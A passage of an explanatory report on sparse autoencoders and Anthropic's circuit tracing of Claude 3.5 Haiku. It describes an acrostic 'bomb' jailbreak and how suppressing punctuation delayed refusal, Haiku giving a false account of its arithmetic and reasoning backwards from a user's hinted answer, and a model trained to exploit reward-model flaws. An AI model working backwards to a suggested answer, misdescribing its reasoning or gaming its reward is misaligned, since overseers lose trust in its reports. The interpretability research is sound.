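W is the table of all the encoder weights. In the example, suppose that *k* is 1 and each feature's encoder weights equal its direction. The three totals are then 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps the 5, which is the total for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly.

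With a quota, researchers can choose the number of active features instead of searching for a suitable λ. In OpenAI's tests, the quota also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. But it forces every token to use exactly *k* features, so a comma gets as many as a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of features per token.

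### Two dictionaries at production scale

Anthropic studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using. The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream because working with it took less computation than working with the MLP neurons. They did not disclose the model's size.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
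| Features in the dictionary | About 1, 4 and 34 million (three dictionaries) | 16 million |
| Position in the network | Halfway through | Five sixths of the way through |
| How features are kept sparse | L1 penalty, with fewer than 300 active per token on average | The *k* largest |
| Dead features | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |

A dead feature is one that is never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest Claude dictionary had only about 12 million live features. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. To reduce the number of dead features, it started the encoder with the same weights as the decoder and added a second training goal of using dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. As a result, the GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million live features, more than the nominally larger Claude dictionary.

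Many of the Claude features were more abstract than those in the earlier one-layer model. Some were active for the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into these features, because having a feature for deception does not mean that a model deceives.

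### Labelling and testing the features

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers look at the passages where it is most active and describe what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. Templeton and colleagues tested some of their labels by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages per feature, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). For four features with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the label fitted almost all the passages where the feature was most active. It fitted less reliably where the feature was less active, and the bridge feature was also slightly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

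The researchers had picked those four because they were easy to interpret, so the result does not apply to the whole dictionary. Their comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons is better evidence. They had Claude 3 Opus write explanations and then predict activations on new text, and the features were significantly easier to interpret than the neurons. For 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so most features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

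Testing can greatly change a feature's label. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and other faults, and the researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. Forcing the feature to a high value on a correct program made Claude produce a false error message. When the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the fault.

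Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their features matched concepts they expected a good dictionary of features to contain. They assembled 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, and measured how well the best single feature performed on each. Scores on GPT-4 improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training did not use these tasks. The test assumes that the model uses the concepts people choose.

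### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known test, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude with the bridge feature. They clamped it, or held it fixed throughout the run, at ten times the highest activation they had recorded for it. Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic then briefly let the public try a version of the model with the feature turned up, which it called a research demonstration. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when users asked the model how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

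This is evidence from intervention, the middle of the three grades. The researchers had labelled the feature based on the texts that activated it, and the effect of activating it elsewhere matched the label. But ten times the recorded maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the demonstration does not show how much the feature matters in an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on social bias, describes these early steering tests as qualitative.

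Steering is also hard to adjust. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt by outsiders to reproduce the effect in an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters, reports that steering worked best at a strength of about half the typical size of a layer's activations. The workable range around that strength was narrow, and it was hard to find one setting that suited different prompts. Steering with several Eiffel Tower features at once worked only slightly better than steering with one.

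### What the dictionaries missed

OpenAI measured how much its dictionary missed by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4's initial training.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which is the share of the damage from setting all the activations to zero that the reconstruction avoids. Suppose a model's normal prediction error is 2.0 and rises to 12.0 when the activations are zero. A reconstruction with an error of 2.18 then scores 98.2%. But setting all the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. A rise from 2.0 to 2.18 could be a serious loss, since developers use enormous amounts of computing power to get small improvements. For this reason, Gao and colleagues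 preferred the comparison with training compute.

Anthropic instead looked for features matching particular concepts, such as London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it had the information. The researchers gave it prompts that named a borough, took the five most active features at the last token, and had a person judge whether any of the features' labels specifically indicated that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, only about 60% of the boroughs had a matching feature.

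Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The dictionaries had features for almost all the chemical elements that appeared often in the training text, but not for rarely mentioned ones. The same was true of cities, animals and foods. In the dictionary with 12 million live features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The other two dictionaries followed the same rule, with the threshold set by their own number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance.

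A reconstruction may preserve a concept even when the dictionary has no single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. Someone searching the dictionary for a single New York City feature would still not find one.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The method does not determine which level is right. Templeton and colleagues thought they might be orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all in every layer with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude.

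### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary records the concepts a model uses, retraining it should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on open-weight models. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest available match in the other. A pair counted as shared if the features' encoder weights and directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

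In a small model with 160 million parameters, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with larger dictionaries of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. So any single dictionary probably leaves out concepts that another would have found.

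Autoencoders that kept features sparse with an L1 penalty, as Anthropic's did, had a larger proportion of their features in common than those that used a quota, as OpenAI's did. But the proportion was lower for larger dictionaries, and the largest Claude dictionary and the GPT-4 one were both over a hundred times larger than the Llama one. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the model's true features.

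*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the disagreement between runs matters less than the percentages suggest. The features that reappeared from run to run accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. Those that changed had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Groups of these changing features also covered the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided the region differently. The findings are encouraging for research on a model's most important features, but less helpful for compiling a complete inventory, since the boundaries between many of its entries depend on chance.

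### Labels that are too generous

A feature's label can fit every passage a researcher looks at and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well on a common automatic test, because the test penalised missed activations much more than falsely predicted ones.

The opposite check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues called this property sensitivity and said they had trouble measuring it, but they confirmed that the bridge feature was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features whose labels scored over 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability but that were never active on new text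 written to match. For three of the eight, the cause may be how the new passages began. Other features had low interpretability scores but labels that made sense to a person.

Some features respond to the right concept but stop responding when the wording changes. Some autoencoders let only the top *k* features activate. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that rare features only just rank among them, so a paraphrase with the same meaning can push them out. Other features miss some cases of their concept. A feature might be active for most words that begin with L but not for "lion", because a more specific lion feature is active instead. This problem is called feature absorption. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic labelling, describes it as a feature having arbitrary exceptions to the concept it appears to track.

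The strongest challenge to the usual scores is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). It first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 present at a time. Each type explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, the type OpenAI used for GPT-4, found 43%. The concepts missing from Claude's dictionary were also rare ones.

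They then trained autoencoders on two open-weight models but held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of using the features to edit facts in the model, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

The experiment shows that a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. It doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because each handicapped version could still learn a good deal. One had fixed directions but could learn when to activate each feature. Another could move its directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, and a direction at that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point. Better measures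 may be possible. In vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that some measures clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, although several others did not.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with simpler probes

These problems would matter little in practice if the features were still useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tested whether they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

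They chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. The researchers read activations at layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The last set used jailbreaks and harmless requests absent from training, so a detector that had merely learned the quirks of the training prompts would do badly on it.

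The team expected features to have an advantage here. A linear probe uses every number in the activations and can pick up accidental patterns. They thought a detector limited to a few meaningful features would have to rely on the concept itself.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best single feature did clearly worse, even on the training prompts. Detectors that combined between about five and twenty features worked nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

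Another test suggested that the autoencoder was discarding useful information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Its score was about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected the data before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

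Templeton and colleagues had compared features with linear probes in 2024 and reached a conclusion more favourable to features. In most of their cases, steering along the probe's direction failed even where steering with a feature worked. But they built each probe from the same few examples used to find the feature, whereas the DeepMind team had thousands. Templeton's team also tested steering, while the DeepMind team tested detection. Together, the two studies suggest that a ready-made dictionary of features is most useful when examples are scarce.

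Even that advantage is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors in a range of difficult settings. Features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, but promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

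### The defence

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test the main claims about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, that detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and decide which features the detector may use.

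Another commenter thought the comparison favoured the probe from the start. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, and the probe learns exactly the concept in the researchers' examples. The model might represent harm slightly differently from how the researchers define it. A feature for the model's version would match the researchers' labels less well but could better predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

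One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so the failure counts against the method whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it. He also said that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several other practical tests had failed, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived.

The objections are sound. The experiment used one model and one task, and it cannot show that dictionaries describe the model incorrectly. But it does undermine a practical argument for dictionaries, that their features would detect dangerous behaviour better than any simpler method. Marks himself accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate list of a model's concepts should lower their expectations. He had never thought such a list was necessary, and expected that if interpretability was going to be useful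 at all, even vague interpretability would be useful.

### The technique in 2026

The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool and still expected them to help with puzzling failures. One participant in the discussion compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may or may not correspond to anything real. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders this way get hypotheses that they must check by other means. For example, OpenAI used one to find a feature in GPT-4o linked to a misaligned persona, then tested the feature by steering the model with it.

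Much of the research in 2026 has been about reliability instead of size. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* recommends that researchers test every dictionary on paraphrased text and publish the result alongside the usual scores. The check requires only one more pass through the test data. In the paper's experiments, it was the only measure that distinguished two autoencoders with nearly identical reconstruction error, sparsity and numbers of live features.

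Even a reliable dictionary would list only the features present at one point in the network. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many features are spread over several layers, and that a dictionary for the middle of the model therefore captures only the part that earlier layers have already computed. Explaining how Claude gets from a question to an answer requires following features from layer to layer.

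## Tracing the steps of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for following features from layer to layer and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the findings. The method produces attribution graphs, each covering one prompt and one output token.

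### Replacing the neurons

A sparse autoencoder can show that a feature is present but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. It uses many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to find circuits in 2024, and Anthropic extended their approach.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

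f*ᵢ* = JumpReLU(e*ᵢ* · x)

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ*ᵢ* f*ᵢ* · d*ᵢ*(ℓ), over all features in layers up to and including ℓ

The symbols are the same as for sparse autoencoders, except that x is the residual stream at the feature's own layer and each feature has a separate direction d*ᵢ*(ℓ) for every layer ℓ it contributes to. JumpReLU leaves its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training again reduces a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, but the error now measures the difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers.

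The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and a separate transcoder for each layer uses a new feature each time. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with separate transcoders, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, and the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

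The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. The team also trained a transcoder with 10 million features on a small research model with 18 layers, and its error was 11.5%. When features replaced all of the research model's MLP neurons, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger error.

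### A replacement model for one prompt

A copy whose output differs from the original's so often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt, called a local replacement model. They run Haiku on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. In the copy, they then freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values and add the differences back as error terms.

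The corrected copy is built to give exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the matching output is no evidence that it uses the same mechanism. The error terms represent whatever the features don't capture. They can affect later features, but they have no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret them.

With attention and scaling frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear, and the researchers can calculate it exactly. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

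edge(s → t) = f*ₛ* · Σ_ℓ d*ₛ*(ℓ) · J(ℓ → t) · e*ₜ*

The sum runs from the source feature's layer to the layer just before the target's. J(ℓ → t) is a table that describes how a change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and the source's position alters the residual stream where the target reads it. It combines all routes along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features, which appear as separate edges.

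As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and a Texas feature with an activation of 2 adds the direction (1, 2) at one layer. A feature at a later layer, which promotes the answer "Austin", has encoder weights (0.5, 1). If both features are at the same token and nothing rescales the stream, the edge between them is 2 × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1), or 5. If the Texas feature is at an earlier token, an attention head must carry its direction to the later one. With one head that gives the earlier token a weight of 0.4 and copies the direction unchanged, the edge is 0.4 × 5, or 2.

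A feature's incoming edges add up to the total that goes into its JumpReLU. For example, if the Austin feature receives 5 from the Texas feature, 3 from a feature for capitals and −1 from an error term, its total is 7. With a threshold of 4, it is active, but without the Texas feature's contribution its total would be 2 and it would be inactive.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to one. In the example, Texas provides 5/9 of the input to the Austin feature. If a Dallas feature provides half the input to Texas, the path through Texas gives Dallas 5/18 of the influence on Austin. With N as the table of all these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is:

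N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.

A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature after reading the text that activates it, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They do this by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked for every kind of group. Some grouping is necessary because the features are often too specific. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

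The diagram describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, researchers change the activations of a group of features in Haiku itself and compare the effects with the diagram. The test is weaker for neighbouring features, because the experiment reuses the frozen attention patterns, which nearly guarantees the predicted direct effect. Effects several steps later are more informative, and changes in Haiku's answer are the best evidence. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects.

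### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

The attribution graph contained both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promoted the names of capitals in general, and this group also helped activate the features that promoted "Austin". The shortcut consisted of direct edges from Dallas to Austin and operated alongside the two-step route.

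Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but barely changed those that promoted capitals, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promoted capitals but not those for Texas. When they suppressed the group that promoted capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

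The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers traced a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but those that were not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

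This intervention is strong evidence that Haiku did not rely only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. If it had, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital. The experiment does not show how often Haiku reasons this way about other facts, or how much the memorised link contributed.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose each word in turn and look for a rhyme only at the end.

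Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". Activating a feature for "green" produced a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word. The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line by promoting "like", which sets up the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the intervention on 25 poems sampled at random rather than selected for success, activating features for "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, activating the "green" feature led Haiku to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, which may be because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks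 features for some words.

### Mental addition

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. The graph showed two main sets of paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

Features that respond to particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, work like entries in a table of memorised sums. This intermediate step is needed because a single feature cannot go straight from the separate numbers to "the sum is 5". A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both sums that make 5, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which make 4 and 6.

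When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, not the method Haiku described. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately.

The researchers came closer to predicting Haiku's behavior for addition than for most of the other cases. They could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which gave complete descriptions of the features within that range. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in very different text, including astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing the feature with the one for numbers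 ending in 9 and 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998, as the researchers' account of addition implies.

Some details still surprised Ameisen and colleagues. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. They also admit that they mislabelled several of these features when they had only text examples to go by. They would probably label features less accurately for concepts that nobody can test as thoroughly as arithmetic.

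### One circuit in three languages

The researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had the same basic structure. Shared features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

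Lindsey and colleagues could change each part of the computation separately. Features from an English prompt about synonyms made Haiku give a synonym in whichever language it was using, and features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym test set the features to six times their normal activation, and the effect began at about four times. These results count as intervention evidence, but the changes were stronger than would occur in ordinary use.

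The evidence that Haiku widely shares features between languages is only correlational. The team ran translated paragraphs through Haiku and counted the features active in both languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

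### Declining to answer about strangers

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it cannot find a record of him, but for Michael Jordan it answers "Basketball". The graphs suggested that Haiku declines by default, because features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant feed into the features that lead to "I can't answer". For a familiar name, features for known people and known answers suppress these "can't answer" features.

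Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt caused Haiku to make up a sport for him, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. The same mechanism helped explain an error Haiku made without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

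These interventions support the account but show that it is incomplete. Under the account, activating the unknown-name features should have made Haiku decline the Jordan question, but this was not enough. Many of the other changes worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A jailbreak, letter by letter

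One jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of several words, then asked Haiku to combine the letters and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

The graph suggested that separate paths supplied each letter and that Haiku did not combine them into the concept of a bomb before writing the word. After it wrote the word, the features for harmful requests were still mostly inactive, because Haiku had not connected the word with the request for instructions. They became active once its own answer mentioned making a bomb. Activating a "make a bomb" feature earlier could produce an immediate refusal, but activating more general bomb features raised the chance of an immediate refusal only to 6%.

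Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help Haiku change course. The researchers therefore guessed that asking Haiku to avoid punctuation would delay its refusal, and this did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. This is a modest case of using an explanation to predict Haiku's behaviour on a new prompt. But the explanation missed part of the cause. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features, Haiku mostly refused more directly if attention was frozen, but continued to comply if attention was allowed to respond. The main mechanism therefore seems to run through attention, which the graph does not explain.

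### Reasoning, refusals and hidden aims

The researchers also compared Haiku's written reasoning with its internal steps. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku using the square root of 64, as its reasoning stated. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but Haiku could not calculate the cosine. When a user suggested a final answer of 4, Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to report a cosine of 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reported cosine to match, but did not change the result of the square-root problem. This test also counts as prediction on new prompts, though the prompts were only variations of two artificial examples.

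Interventions supported other results. Given a description of a pregnant patient, Haiku represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, although the prompt never named it. It suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits another diagnosis it had represented. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such a simple case does not make the model's medical answers trustworthy.

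To study refusal more broadly, researchers at Anthropic traced Haiku's computation on 200 harmful prompts. Features for specific dangers, active mainly in ordinary text, fed into more general features for harmful requests, which were active mainly in conversations. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about the specific dangers during its initial training and connected them to refusal when it was trained as an assistant. They inferred this history from the finished model, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

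The last case used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 matching texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the model's chance of adding an unwanted verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

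### Success rate and labour

All these examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They call the cases "existence proofs", which is fair because the results establish that Haiku can plan a rhyme or infer a U.S. state the prompt doesn't name, but not how often it does.

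Anthropic estimates that each graph also takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing takes additional time. Since a graph explains a single token, an answer of 300 tokens would require 300 graphs, or 300 to 600 hours at one or two hours each. Most of those tokens would be routine, but someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

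The copy underlying the graph becomes less reliable across more layers. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a reasonably good rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. But when the team made the same change in the research model and its copy, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and they differed more in later layers.

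The method can fail completely on unusual text. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and letters, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around safeguards often write unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very probably miss important computation in a safety audit, and that finding nothing would be only slight evidence that a model was safe.

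The cross-layer design may introduce errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model of logical operations whose real circuit was known. The transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers, and the usual sparsity penalty encouraged it to do so. The paper grew out of a one-week project, according to a LessWrong post about it, and offers only preliminary evidence from real language models. If the effect occurs in Haiku, it casts more doubt on the direct edge from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas, because the error removes steps rather than adding them.

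### The missing half of attention

The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not how the model found that earlier mention, which is the interesting question. Induction heads are a likely explanation, but the graph does not show them.

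Answers to multiple-choice questions are harder to trace. When Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked its answer, "B", to features that were active on option B, but did not show how Haiku identified that option as correct. The researchers found three features that marked correct answers and confirmed that they affected the response, but had to guess how attention used them. They report many other cases in which a graph was essentially useless because it left out the attention computation.

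An attention head computes its attention scores by comparing the residual stream at two positions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore proposed attributing each score to pairs of features, one from each position. This would make the graphs much more complicated, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features and several heads may share the same task.

### Extensions since March 2025

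Researchers have tried several ways to explain attention. *Circuit Insights* (2025) calculates how much each earlier token contributed to a feature through a particular head. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse, and draws graphs of a sparse version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Another paper, cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), works on tracing attention through interactions between features. Standard graphs still leave attention unexplained. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) extends circuit tracing to linear probes but continues to treat attention as fixed.

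*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features to reduce the work of labelling supernodes. But human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to models that process images as well as text.

The method is used most widely on open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and EleutherAI published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the same formula for edges to study whether languages share representations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that Hanna and Ameisen studied rhymes again with a stricter standard for planning. To count as a plan, a feature must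 predict the word before the model writes it and affect whether the model writes it.

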